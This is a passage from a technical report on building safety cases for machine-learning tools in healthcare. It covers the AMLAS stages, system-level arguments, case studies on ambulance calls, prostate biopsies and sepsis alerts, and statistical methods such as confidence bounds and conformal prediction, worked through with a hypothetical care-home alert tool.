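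Eight specialists and the model sorted the same test cases into four groups: urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson et al., 2021) reports that the model labelled 13 urgent cases as routine, while one specialist did so 20 times. This is good evidence that the model makes that error less often than that specialist.

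The comparison leaves several gaps in an argument that patients would be safe. The specialists differed from one another, so somebody has to justify the choice of standard. Some errors are also worse than others, since a patient with an urgent condition who is sent for observation may lose their sight. In a clinic, a person would see the model's suggestion before deciding, and the comparison does not show how many of the 13 errors that person would catch. It also does not show that the clinic has the same scanners and mix of patients as the test.

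Ward and Habli later wrote a separate pattern for arguing that people can interpret a model's output, again with the retinal system as their example. Hawkins and colleagues suggest testing this by showing clinicians the tissue maps without the diagnosis and seeing whether they can make sense of them.

### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS covers the whole development of a model in six stages. Developers work through the stages as they build the model, and return to an earlier one when a later one reveals a problem. Each stage ends with a completed argument pattern, and together these patterns form the safety case for the model. The process involves a lot of paperwork. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), an independent application of AMLAS to emergency braking for pedestrians, lists 34 pieces of evidence that the process produces.

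| Stage | Input | Claim | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its setting and the model's role | The model meets its share of the requirements in this setting | The hazard analysis and a description of the care pathway |
| 2. Requirements | The model's share of the requirements | The measurable requirements are a valid translation of that share, and the model meets them | Expert review; simulation |
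| 3. Data | The measurable requirements | The data are sufficient for development, testing and verification | Checks on the data; a log of how the team collected and processed them |
| 4. Model learning | The measurable requirements; development data; internal test data | The team developed the model in a sufficient way | Internal test results; a log of the team's choices |
| 5. Verification | The finished model; the measurable requirements; data its developers have not seen | The model meets each requirement, and the check was independent | Test results; sometimes a mathematical proof |
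| 6. Deployment | The verified model; descriptions of the real system; realistic scenarios | The requirements still hold when the model is part of the system, and will continue to hold | Tests of the whole system; a trial under supervision; a monitoring plan |

**Scoping** should catch a model that works well elsewhere but not where staff will use it. Hawkins and colleagues mention models that predict deaths among intensive care patients with COVID-19, which are very sensitive to the hospital's criteria for admitting patients to intensive care. Those criteria vary with demand and the number of beds. The scoping pattern also assumes that somebody has already identified the right safety requirements for the system. AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as an input, so the care-home tool's limit of 25 uncaught deteriorations a year would have to come from elsewhere.

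**Requirements** define the model's share of the system's safety in terms that a test can measure. AMLAS users must always set requirements for performance and for robustness, meaning that the model still works when its inputs differ somewhat from the training data. A typical failure at this stage would be to set no separate limits for missed cancers and false alarms, so that a cancer-screening model with high overall accuracy still misses too many cancers.

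This translation is harder than it looks. Paterson and colleagues say that a single number can rarely define safe performance, but they use one in their worked example, a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. The car must detect a nearby sign in 95% of video frames. The paper combines this requirement with limits on false detections and position errors, and translates all three into a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90. A detector that found 90% of signs and never raised a false alarm could score 0.90 and pass, although it would miss twice as many signs as the car's requirement allows. Paterson and colleagues do ask for a justification that the score guarantees the original limits, but here that would require a higher threshold or a separate limit on missed signs. The care-home requirement avoids the problem by stating the miss rate directly.

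**Data** must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. As an example of poor balance, Hawkins and colleagues cite a DeepMind model for detecting sudden kidney failure, which was trained on data from patients who were 93.6% male. If a test set had the same mix and kidney failure were equally common in both sexes, a model that detected every case in men and none in women would still detect about 94% of all cases.

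Completeness is difficult because each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. If the care-home team divides residents by four age bands, sex, dementia, diabetes, heart failure and beta-blocker use, there are 128 groups. A thousand recorded deteriorations would average about eight per group, far too few to check a 5% miss rate in each. The team can look for empty groups and explain why they do not matter, but it cannot test every group.

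A model's accuracy depends on its labels, which record the right answer for each case. In one study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model for retinal images made 30% fewer errors when the same three specialists settled the labels by adjudication instead of a majority vote. The care-home team would also have to decide what counts as a deterioration. If the team used hospital admissions as the label, the model would learn to predict which residents staff send to hospital. Residents who had asked to be treated in the home would seem never to deteriorate.

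**Model learning** covers how the team chose and trained the model. The most common failure is overfitting, in which a model learns quirks of its training records and then does badly on new patients. Internal test data, which the team keeps out of training, should reveal this. The team also records why it chose one kind of model over another. For example, a decision tree may suit some medical predictions better than a neural network because clinicians can follow its reasoning. If several models meet every requirement, choosing between them is partly a value judgement. A care home might have to choose between a model that misses fewer deteriorations and one that leads staff to wake fewer residents at night for needless checks.

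**Verification** repeats the tests with data that the developers have never seen, preferably from other hospitals or care homes and, for critical tools, with a separate team. The check on the retrained AI Clinician would not have met this standard because it used the same records as the training. The verifiers try to make the model fail. If a chest X-ray classifier has to tolerate images rotated by up to 15 degrees, they test it on rotated images, which could reveal that it recognises tumours only when the image is straight. Care-home verifiers could shift each blood pressure reading by the known error of the cuff and see whether alerts disappear.

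Paterson and colleagues accept that verification data will contain a higher proportion of difficult cases than occurs in practice. The miss rate on such data is therefore not the rate that residents would experience. The care-home team would need an ordinary sample of deteriorations to test its 5% limit, as well as a difficult sample to find weaknesses. Mathematical proof plays a smaller part. It can show that a classification will not change if every pixel changes by less than some tiny amount, but this is little evidence that the model would classify a badly taken scan correctly. In 2025, the methods also could not handle many of the networks that industry uses.

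**Deployment** should catch problems that arise when staff use the model on real equipment. Under the 2021 guidance, developers should predict the model's errors and design the rest of the system to cope with them. The 2025 version puts more emphasis on logging assumptions about the equipment and setting, and on having the team check them before and during use. For example, developers often compress a model to run on a cheaper device, which may make it less accurate. A care-home team that did this would have to repeat its verification tests on the tablets carers use.

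### Changes for healthcare

NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) is meant for manufacturers who already know AMLAS. It mainly adds the explicit involvement of health professionals, who should help to describe the care pathway, decide the scope, write the requirements, judge the data, design realistic scenarios and assess the tool in practice. These jobs fall in stages 1, 2, 3 and 6. The list includes nothing in stage 4, where the team chooses between models that miss more patients and models that raise more false alarms. That choice needs a clinician at least as much as judging the data does, and because the list is not meant to be rigid, manufacturers can involve one there too.

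NHS Digital also warns that a high score may be weak evidence of how a model performs on rare conditions, because the test data may include hardly any patients who have them. It recommends adding requirements for "soft constraints", such as whether a clinician can understand the output, where these affect safety. These requirements are harder to test, and people define the terms differently, so it recommends that engineers and clinicians agree on them early. Manufacturers should also set a requirement for data drift, which occurs when patients in live use come to differ from those in the training data.

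Bias gets separate treatment because it does not appear by name among AMLAS's four properties of good data. NHS Digital warns that past records may be biased even when they come from the hospital where the tool will be used. Those records reflect years of changing staff, equipment, procedures and patients, so they may be highly relevant and still teach the model to treat some groups worse.

The last change is in how responsibilities are divided. The manufacturer understands the model, but the hospital or care home sees it working every day, so they must agree in advance on who monitors the tool and who approves changes to it. A manufacturer that proposes to do both alone should have to show that it can.

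The guidance refers to claims by their numbers in the 2021 patterns, but the 2025 article rearranged the deployment pattern. NHS Digital attaches routine monitoring to claim G6.3, which was about continued safety in use in 2021 but is about integration testing in the 2025 version. A manufacturer that followed both the guidance and the 2025 article literally would put its monitoring plan under the wrong claim.

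### The system around the model

AMLAS covers only the model and its immediate connections. York's companion method for the wider system is SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments). In Habli and colleagues' summary, its top claim is that the system is sufficiently safe "throughout its entire operational life". The argument then divides into two parts, one about safety within the conditions the designers planned for and the other about what happens outside them.

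For the care-home tool, the planned conditions include readings every morning and evening and a senior carer on every shift. The first part of the argument would show that the requirements on software and staff control each hazard in those conditions. The second would cover events such as a wifi failure, or the arrival of a resident recovering from surgery who is unlike anyone in the training data. The home would have to notice that the tool was no longer reliable and return to manual checks. An AMLAS argument alone could easily leave this out, since the model itself would be working as before.

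People writing a safety case also need to know how staff actually work, which may differ from the written procedure. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intravenous drugs in intensive care. Under the procedure, nurses were supposed to have a written prescription before giving a drug, but in emergencies doctors sometimes told them to go ahead and wrote the prescription afterwards. An AI system that required an electronic prescription before proceeding would comply with the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

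In a system argument, the team can also count safeguards outside the model. The care-home software might include a fixed rule that raises an alert whenever blood oxygen falls below a certain level, whatever the model estimates. If the rule catches some deteriorations that the model misses, the team can set a less demanding requirement for the model. The rule helps only to the extent that staff would not have caught those deteriorations anyway.

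Habli and colleagues' BIG argument ("balanced, integrated and grounded") combines four kinds of argument. The top one is an ethics argument about whether the benefits and risks are fairly shared. Below it are one or more system arguments based on SACE. Each system argument rests on arguments about the models inside the system, which may be purpose-specific models of the kind AMLAS covers, general-purpose models such as large language models, or both.

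Joining the arguments for the care system and the trained model lets a reader trace a harm to a patient down to a decision about training, and back. In the sepsis work, for instance, the danger of a sudden change in dose led to an extra penalty in the model's training. Without such links, a developer might improve a score that has nothing to do with any hazard. However, the BIG argument is still mostly a plan. The paper illustrates its parts with different systems, including a dressing robot, a wildfire satellite and a sepsis model, but does not take any one system through the whole structure. It calls for case studies as an urgent need.

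### Cardiac arrest in ambulance calls

A study in Wales shows why the system argument matters. Ambulance call handlers fail to recognise around 25% of cardiac arrests that happen outside hospital, and each minute's delay before defibrillation reduces the chance of survival by 10%. The Danish company Corti makes software that listens to emergency calls and alerts the call handler to signs of cardiac arrest. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan to develop a safety case for the software's use by the Welsh Ambulance Service. Three members of the team worked for Corti, an interest the paper declares.

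The team planned to first analyse the hazards and write a high-level argument, then turn the requirements for the ambulance service into requirements for the software, and finally test the software in a simulated control room. They would measure how quickly call handlers recognised an arrest and acted on it, and ask the handlers about their workload. They also planned to interview 15 to 20 ambulance staff about safety.

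It was clear before the work began that the software might not handle calls in Welsh. Corti had trained it on American and Australian English, Danish and Swedish, and was still testing it on British English. Few people report a cardiac arrest in Welsh, so there might never be enough calls to train the model properly. In AMLAS terms, this is a gap in the completeness of the data. The safety case could either provide evidence that the software handles Welsh calls or exclude them from its scope. If it excluded them, call handlers would need to know that the lack of an alert during a Welsh call gave no information about whether the patient was in cardiac arrest.

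A larger problem emerged in Denmark. In a study of past calls, the software had recognised cardiac arrests better and faster than people did. In a later live trial, the software again recognised arrests better than call handlers did, but the call handlers who received its alerts did not do significantly better than those who did not. The trial did not investigate why. Sujan and colleagues suggest that too many false alarms may have made the call handlers lose confidence in the software, or that Danish call handlers were already so good that there was little room to improve.

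Because the result was not statistically significant, the trial gives no firm support for the most important claim, that more people with a cardiac arrest get help in time, though it does not prove that the alerts were useless. The developers could have completed every stage of an argument about the model and still lacked this evidence.

The University of York has since reported that the Welsh team finished describing the operating environment and setting the safety requirements for the clinical system, which is roughly the first step of the plan. The later steps cover whether the software can meet those requirements and whether call handlers in Wales would do better with it.

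### Prostate biopsies

In *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (2025), Jia, Verrill and colleagues argue that a regulator's approval gives confidence in how a company developed a system, but may not be enough for a hospital to use it safely. The hospital can introduce new hazards through the way it fits the system into its care pathway or connects it to other software.

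Paterson and colleagues report that use of the prostate tool revealed a hazard that nobody had identified at the design stage. The tool could correctly detect cancer in a sample but mark too little of the affected tissue. A test of detection alone would count this as a success, but a pathologist who relied on the marking might underestimate how far the cancer extended. The discovery led the team to return to its original hazard analysis, which had been incomplete. This shows the value of linking the deployment stage to the first stage.

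Clare Verrill also led Articulate Pro, a study of a commercial AI system for reading prostate biopsies at three specialist NHS centres. *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting* reports that pathologists used AI for 1,049 of the study's 1,613 cases. In one part of the study, they made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's output. After seeing it, they changed the diagnosis or cancer grade for 21 of 386 patients (5.4%). For five patients (1.3% of the 386), the change could have affected treatment. Using AI reduced the average time to produce a report.

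The University of Oxford's *Study shows AI can be safely deployed in NHS prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) presents 21 changed diagnoses as evidence of safety. This is better evidence than a test of the software alone because it measures what pathologists do with the AI's advice. But a changed diagnosis is only an improvement if the new one is right. A safety case would need to show how many of the 21 changes were correct, and whether seeing the AI's output from the start led pathologists to make mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. Because only five of the changes could affect treatment, even one harmful change would greatly alter the balance of benefit and harm.

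### The limits of patterns

A pattern may not fit the tool. York designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples with known answers. The AI Clinician learned from rewards, so its safety engineers could use AMLAS's stages on hazards and requirements but had to devise their own test for unsafe doses. Paterson and colleagues accept that applying AMLAS to other kinds of machine learning needs further work.

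People may also fill in the blanks in a pattern without thinking. In Paterson and colleagues' example, the author fills the space for the system description with a document title, "System and architecture report 2.04". This is correct GSN, but it would be equally correct if the report were out of date or described another product. A diagram with every blank filled looks finished, and a busy reviewer may not open the documents it cites.

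Automation could make this worse. *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo filled in patterns, with the retinal system's argument as an example to follow. The researchers ran each experiment five times because the answers varied. The far more capable models now available can no doubt write a more fluent argument. That could save a lot of clerical work, but it would also remove one of the few signs of a careless safety case, bad writing. The team would still have to check whether the evidence was true of its own tool and patients.

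There is little evidence so far on whether patterns make tools safer. None of the published applications compared a team that used the patterns with a similar team that did not. They do show that teams can use AMLAS and that it sometimes leads them to find a problem. York researchers who helped create AMLAS also worked on the AI Clinician and prostate studies, so the independent work on emergency braking is especially useful, although it is not about healthcare.

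Finally, the patterns do not specify how much evidence is enough. Many claims in AMLAS state that the data, the development or the tests are "sufficient", and many of these have a blank where the author must justify the word. Paterson and colleagues list how to choose precise safety metrics and how to justify data requirements among the open questions. For the care-home tool, the verification pattern has a place for a report showing that the model missed no more than 5% of deteriorations, but a report based on 40 deteriorations would fit the pattern as well as one based on 4,000.

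## Performance figures and their uncertainty

A test produces a count, such as 12 missed deteriorations out of 300. The care-home requirement concerns the rate at which the tool will miss deteriorations in use, which nobody can observe directly. The team therefore uses the count to calculate an upper confidence bound, the highest miss rate still compatible with the count at a stated confidence level, usually 95%. The tool passes if this bound is no higher than the 5% limit. For the same percentage of misses, a test on 40 deteriorations gives a much higher bound than a test on 4,000.

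### From a count to a bound

Suppose a tool misses *x* of *n* deteriorations. For any possible miss rate *p*, the binomial distribution gives the probability of *x* misses or fewer. The higher the true rate, the luckier the tool would have to be to do so well. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%:

Σ<sub>*i* = 0 to *x*</sub> C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup> (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *i*</sup> = 0.05,

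where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* cases from *n*.

Clopper and Pearson published this method in 1934. Scholz (2007), in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters Relating to the Binomial, Negative Binomial*, shows that the bound is the 95th percentile of a beta distribution with parameters *x* + 1 and *n* − *x*, which a spreadsheet can calculate in one cell. Statisticians call the method exact because, whatever the true rate, at least 95% of tests would give a bound above it. This does not mean there is a 95% probability that this tool's miss rate is below the bound.

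If the tool misses nothing, the equation reduces to (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, and the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For *n* above about 100, this is very close to 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. A claim that the miss rate is at most 1% needs 299 deteriorations with no misses, and a claim of at most 5% needs 59. Some analysts instead assume that the next case will be the first failure and report 1/(*n* + 1), which Scholz calculates is only a 63% upper bound.

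Many performance reports use a simpler formula, the estimate plus or minus a margin based on the normal distribution. With no misses, the margin is zero, as if the tool were known to be perfect. For 12 misses in 300, the formula gives a 95% upper bound of 5.9%, whereas the exact method gives 6.4%. The US standards institute NIST warns in *Confidence intervals* that such approximations may not be accurate enough when failures are few. It recommends the Wilson method for most purposes, which gives 6.3% here. Scholz accepts that methods of this kind produce tighter intervals, but prefers the exact method for accidents and other rare, harmful events because its errors are on the cautious side.

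### Testing the care-home requirement

Suppose the maker tests the alert tool on 300 deteriorations from homes that supplied no training data, and the tool misses 12. The estimated miss rate of 4% is within the limit, but the upper bound is 6.4%, so the claim fails. A tool with a true miss rate of exactly 5% would miss 12 or fewer in about 26% of such tests, so the result is weak evidence that the true rate is below 5%.

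| Deteriorations tested | Missed | Estimate | 95% upper bound | Supports "at most 5%"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 0% | 4.95% | Yes |
| 300 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% | Yes |
| 300 | 12 | 4.0% | 6.4% | No |
| 1,300 | 52 | 4.0% | 5.01% | No |
| 1,350 | 54 | 4.0% | 4.99% | Yes |
| 40, all in residents with dementia | 4 | 10.0% | 21.4% | No |
| 40, all in residents with dementia | 0 | 0% | 7.2% | No |

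If the observed rate stayed at 4%, the maker would need slightly more than 1,300 deteriorations to support the claim. About 1,000 occur across the company's homes each year, so collecting 1,350 would take more than 16 months.

Even then the tool might fail the test by chance. If its true miss rate is 4%, it has about a 15% chance of passing a test with 300 deteriorations and just over a 50% chance with 1,350. It would need roughly 2,700 for an 80% chance. With a true miss rate of 2%, it would have about an 85% chance of passing with only 300. Improving the model may therefore be cheaper than continuing to test it, and a team should work this out before it collects the data.

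The failed test does not show that the tool misses too many deteriorations. The safety case could still claim a miss rate of at most 6.4%. If staff catch half of the misses, up to 32 deteriorations a year could go uncaught instead of 25, and the person responsible for the limit would have to decide whether to accept the difference. It is legitimate to change the requirement openly in this way, but not to write "4%, within the 5% limit" in the safety case.

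The 95% confidence level is also a choice. At 99% confidence, the bound for 12 misses in 300 rises to about 7.5%, and at 90% it falls to 5.9%. A low miss rate stated with low confidence carries a different kind of risk from a higher miss rate stated with high confidence, and Scholz knew of no research on how to balance the two. The confidence level should at least be fixed before anyone sees the results.

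In the same test, 40 of the 300 deteriorations were in residents with dementia, and the tool missed four of them. This does not establish that the tool works less well for these residents, since a tool with a true miss rate of 5% would miss four or more of 40 about 14% of the time. But the true miss rate could also be as high as 21%. As the last row of the table shows, 40 deteriorations are too few to support the claim for this group even if the tool misses none. The maker could collect more cases, and until it does, the home could keep its old schedule of checks for residents with dementia. Whether a higher miss rate for one group is acceptable is also a question of fairness. The team should name the groups it will examine in advance. If it calculates 95% bounds for 20 groups, it should expect up to one bound, on average, to be too low.

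### What a bound leaves out

These calculations all assume that the test cases are independent, correctly labelled and drawn from the same population as the cases the tool will be used on. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, consider uncertainty in three parts of an argument: its assumed context, its evidence and its inferences. A confidence bound covers only sampling error, which is one source of uncertainty in the evidence.

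Distribution shift, a difference between the test data and the data the tool receives in use, is mainly a problem of context. In the 300-event test, the tool missed 10% of deteriorations in residents with dementia and 3.1% in the others. If residents with dementia accounted for 60% of deteriorations in a new home, instead of the 13% in the test, the overall miss rate would be 7.2% at the same two rates. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (2021) identifies such shifts between hospitals, and differences in which data are missing, as a main cause of extra missed cases and false alarms. The safety case should therefore state which residents the bound covers and separately claim that the residents in the test records resemble those in the home. A comparison of ages, illnesses and medicines could support that claim.

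Wrong labels make the evidence unreliable. Suppose that ten real deteriorations were never recorded, perhaps because the residents recovered in bed without a doctor's visit. If the tool also missed all ten, the true result would be 22 misses in 310, an estimated miss rate of 7.1% with an upper bound of about 10%. More data of the same kind would not help, because the new records would have the same gaps. The argument needs a claim about label quality, supported by a review in which clinicians independently label a sample of records.

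Repeated measurements of one person, as in the AI Clinician's records, provide less evidence than the same number of measurements from different people. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of cases per person and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If the 300 deteriorations came from 100 residents with three each, and *ρ* = 0.5, the test is equivalent to about 150 independent cases, and the bound rises from 6.4% to 7.7%. The test report should therefore give the number of residents as well as the number of deteriorations.

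A test gives a misleadingly good result if the maker uses the test data to choose the alert threshold. The maker could lower the threshold until the tool missed only eight of the 300 deteriorations, and then report a bound of 4.8%. But that threshold would be fitted to those 300 cases, and the tool would probably miss more of the next 300. Trying many versions of a model on the same test data causes the same problem. A version with a true miss rate of 5% has a 3.4% chance of passing. If 20 such versions had independent results, there would be a 50% chance that at least one passed. Results on the same records are correlated, so the real chance would be lower, but still well above 3.4%. The safety case needs evidence that the team fixed the model and threshold before it opened the test data, such as a dated protocol and a log of every test.

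When deteriorations are rare, a tool that misses few of them may still not make care safer. Suppose the company has 2,000 residents in 50 homes. That gives 730,000 resident-days a year, of which about 1,000 include a deterioration. A tool that detects 95% of deteriorations and raises a false alarm on only 2% of the other days would produce 950 correct alerts and about 14,600 false ones. Only 6% of alerts would be correct, and each home would have a false alarm on most days. For half of the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.13%. The team should therefore check the tool against its false-alarm limit on the ordinary mix of days, because a test set with equal numbers of sick and well residents would hide the high proportion of false alerts.

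### Bounds and false alarms in a live sepsis tool

In *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe adding a language model to COMPOSER, a sepsis alert that they developed at the University of California San Diego. The language model reads the clinical notes when COMPOSER's score is borderline. On past emergency department records, COMPOSER alone detected 72.9% of sepsis cases, and 22.6% of its alerts were correct. With the language model, 52.9% of alerts were correct, and sensitivity hardly changed. In a 20-bed unit, false alarms would fall from about 18 a day to about four.

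The new version then ran live in two emergency departments for six weeks. It detected 70.8% of sepsis cases, and 58.2% of its alerts were correct. The results held up in live use, which is reassuring, but only 139 patient visits in that period involved sepsis, and the tool missed about 41 of them. The 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 36.5%, so the true rate could be more than one case in three.

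Shashikumar and colleagues compare their results with published figures for Epic's sepsis score, which detected 33% of cases and was correct in 12% of its alerts. The proportions of correct alerts are hard to compare because they depend on how common sepsis is, and the Epic figures come from different patients. About one in six of the San Diego visits involved sepsis. On a ward where one patient in 100 had sepsis, far fewer of the same tool's alerts would be correct, as a proportion of the total.

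The label "false alarm" is also somewhat unclear. Two clinicians on the team reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection at the time, so many of these alerts may have been useful. Clinicians from outside the team would have been more convincing judges.

### Combining test results with evidence from use

Some of the missing doubts can be expressed as numbers. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, break a quantitative safety target into parts, each with its own claim and evidence. Their main equation is

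*p*<sub>unsafe</sub> ≤ *p*<sub>test</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>out</sub> − *p*<sub>detect</sub>) + *p*<sub>out</sub>.

Here *p*<sub>unsafe</sub> is the probability of a dangerous failure without a warning, and this probability must not exceed the target. The upper confidence bound from testing is *p*<sub>test</sub>. The probability that people use the tool outside its intended scope is *p*<sub>out</sub>. The lower confidence bound on the proportion of dangerous failures that a check catches while the tool is running is *p*<sub>detect</sub>.

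The equation treats uses inside and outside the scope separately. The test bound applies to uses inside the scope, and the runtime check removes some of the failures there. There is no representative test data for uses outside the scope, so Kläs and colleagues assume that every such use ends in a dangerous failure. Strictly, the two reductions should be multiplied, as (1 − *p*<sub>out</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>detect</sub>), but the difference is negligible when *p*<sub>out</sub> is small.

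If a check also detects a proportion *p*<sub>detect-out</sub> of the uses outside the scope, the last term becomes *p*<sub>out</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>detect-out</sub>). To allow for wrong labels, the team adds the rate of labelling faults to *p*<sub>test</sub>. This assumes that every labelling fault hides a dangerous failure.

Kläs and colleagues illustrate the method with software that looks for stop signs on German roads. Its target is to miss no more than 0.2% of signs without a warning, at 99.99% confidence. The table shows the highest bound from testing that is allowed as they take more evidence into account.

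| Evidence considered | Highest acceptable test bound | The same, if 0.1% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Testing only | 0.20% | 0.10% |
| Also: 0.05% of uses are outside the scope, for example in France | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Also: a runtime check catches at least 30% of failures | 0.21% | 0.11% |
| Also: a location check catches 49.5% of uses outside the scope | 0.25% | 0.15% |

The accuracy of the labels greatly affects how many misses are acceptable. In a test on 100,000 images, the software has to miss fewer than 149 signs to meet its target if every label is correct, but fewer than 64 if one label in 1,000 may be wrong. A team with a strict target may gain more from checking its labels than from collecting more images.

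The result assumes that the developers did not use the test data in training, that the data represent the intended scope, and that the rest of the system responds safely to a warning. The estimate of use outside the scope rests partly on expert opinion, which must be pessimistic enough to support the stated confidence. Kläs and colleagues recommend software that recognises unfamiliar inputs, but would not normally count it in the equation, because nobody can assemble a representative sample of everything outside the scope. A location check can be counted because its reliability can be measured.

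The paper uses the same confidence level throughout the calculation and does not address the fact that *p*<sub>test</sub> and *p*<sub>detect</sub> are separate bounds, either of which could be wrong. The effect is negligible when each bound has 99.99% confidence, because both are then correct with at least 99.98% confidence, but with 95% confidence in each, the guarantee falls to 90%.

For the care-home tool, suppose that 1% of deteriorations happen to residents outside the scope, such as people on a short stay after surgery, and that labelling faults hide another 1%. The test bound must then be at most (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99 − 0.01, or 3.0%. In a test with 300 deteriorations, the tool could miss at most four, instead of eight if testing were the only consideration.

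A runtime check might recover some of this. Suppose the software displays "unable to assess" when readings look unreliable, and that it did so for six of the 12 missed deteriorations. The estimate for *p*<sub>detect</sub> is 50%, but with only 12 cases the 95% lower bound is about 25%, and a better model would provide even fewer failures on which to test the check. Using that lower bound raises the acceptable test bound to 4.4%, still well below the tool's 6.4%.

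The equation's main advantage is that a team using it must write down a figure for use outside the scope, which many performance reports treat as zero. Kläs and colleagues had not yet applied the method to a real system, and they left the problem of biased and incomplete datasets to later work.

### Uncertainty about one resident

A miss rate of 4% describes the tool's performance over many deteriorations, but a senior carer wants to know how far to trust it about a particular resident on a particular night, whether or not it sends an alert.

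The simplest guide is the model's own estimate, provided it is calibrated, meaning that, for example, about 10% of the residents given a 10% chance of deterioration do deteriorate. A team can check this by grouping residents with similar estimates and counting how many deteriorated. Models often fail this check because they learn their scores from training data and tend to be overconfident. The team can correct the scores with separate data, but the correction may not hold in a home with different residents.

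A model that gave every resident the same average risk would be perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding whom to check. Analysts therefore often use the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). It penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate high-risk from low-risk cases. For safety, the most important errors are those in which the model's estimate of its uncertainty is too low.

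**Uncertainty wrappers** estimate the reliability of each output from outside the model. In *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built them for neural networks that identify types of white blood cell. Each wrapper is a decision tree that sorts cells by features related to input quality, such as whether a cell lies in a dense cluster of similar cells. For each final group, or leaf, it gives an upper limit on the network's error rate at 99% confidence. A user can follow the path through the tree to see why a result is rated doubtful.

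For the care-home tool, a leaf might contain residents who take beta blockers and have one reading missing. Each leaf needs enough data of its own. Jöckel and colleagues removed leaves with fewer than 200 cells for one cell type and fewer than 50 for the others. Under the exact method, 200 cases without an error give a 99% upper bound of 2.3% on the error rate, and 50 give 8.8%.

The blood data came from 100 healthy donors, with about 65,000 measured cells each. The team used the wrappers to calculate a range for the proportion of each cell type in a sample. The ranges were usually wider when the network was wrong, and most contained the true value. In one sample the range was too narrow. Jöckel and colleagues suspect this was because cells from the same donor are not independent. The wrappers' error limits came from nearly 2.3 million cells but only 33 people. Since all the donors were healthy,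 the study gives no direct evidence of how the wrappers would perform on patients who need a diagnosis.

**Conformal prediction** produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) sets out the usual version. The team takes *n* calibration cases that the model has not seen and scores each by how badly the model did, such as one minus the probability it gave to the true outcome. For 90% coverage, the team sorts the scores in ascending order and uses the one at position 0.9(*n* + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new resident, the software lists every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold. The list might be "will deteriorate", "will not deteriorate" or both.

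With 99 calibration cases, the threshold is the 90th lowest score. If the new resident comes from the same population, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so there is a 90% chance that it is one of the lowest 90. This works for any model, although a bad one will often list both outcomes.

The same proof shows why the guarantee holds only on average, since it concerns a resident picked at random and uses no information about who that resident is. Overall coverage of 90% can mean 100% for four-fifths of residents and 50% for the rest. The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) warns that the coverage may fail when the population changes.

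### Conformal prediction for deaths in intensive care

A medical study shows how misleading the average can be. In *Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death*, Shah-Mohammadi, Millar and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to predict whether patients with acute kidney failure would die in hospital, based on the first day's clinical notes. They repeated the question 30 times for each patient and used the probabilities behind the answers for conformal prediction with a target of 90%. The study used 1,354 records, with about equal numbers of deaths and survivors, and half of the records were used for calibration.

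Overall coverage was 90.4%, which met the promised level, but it was 99.7% for patients who died and 81.1% for those who survived. For 67.1% of patients, the prediction set contained both outcomes, so it was certain to be correct but gave the clinician no information about which outcome to expect.

In the paper, 32.9% of patients received a single answer. All the errors came from this group, because no set was empty and a set with both outcomes cannot be wrong. About 29% of the single answers were wrong. Among survivors, 20.1% received a single answer and 18.9% received a wrong one, so nearly all the single answers for survivors predicted death.

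In the original records, 19.3% of patients died, but the researchers balanced the numbers of deaths and survivors to help with the analysis. This made the calibration data unlike the patients a hospital would see. If coverage for each group stayed the same, overall coverage on the original mix would be about 85%, below the guarantee. In a safety case, the 90.4% coverage figure could support a claim about the balanced records, but not one about patients in a real intensive care unit.

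One remedy is to calibrate each group separately, for example residents with and without dementia. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) finds that this gives much stronger guarantees but needs a lot of data, since every group requires its own calibration set. When a calibration set is small, true coverage depends more on which cases happened to be sampled. With 40 calibration cases and a 90% target, there is a 5% chance that the threshold gives true coverage below about 82%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) proposes setting the threshold so that coverage reaches a stated minimum with a stated confidence, much like the bound on a miss rate. This claim is better suited to a safety case, although it still applies to a population rather than an individual.

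Neither guarantee applies to a single resident, who will either deteriorate tonight or not, however much data the team has. The team can at most define groups narrow enough to matter to carers and large enough to test. The display should avoid wording such as "90% certain for this resident", which the method does not justify.

### Using evidence from before the test

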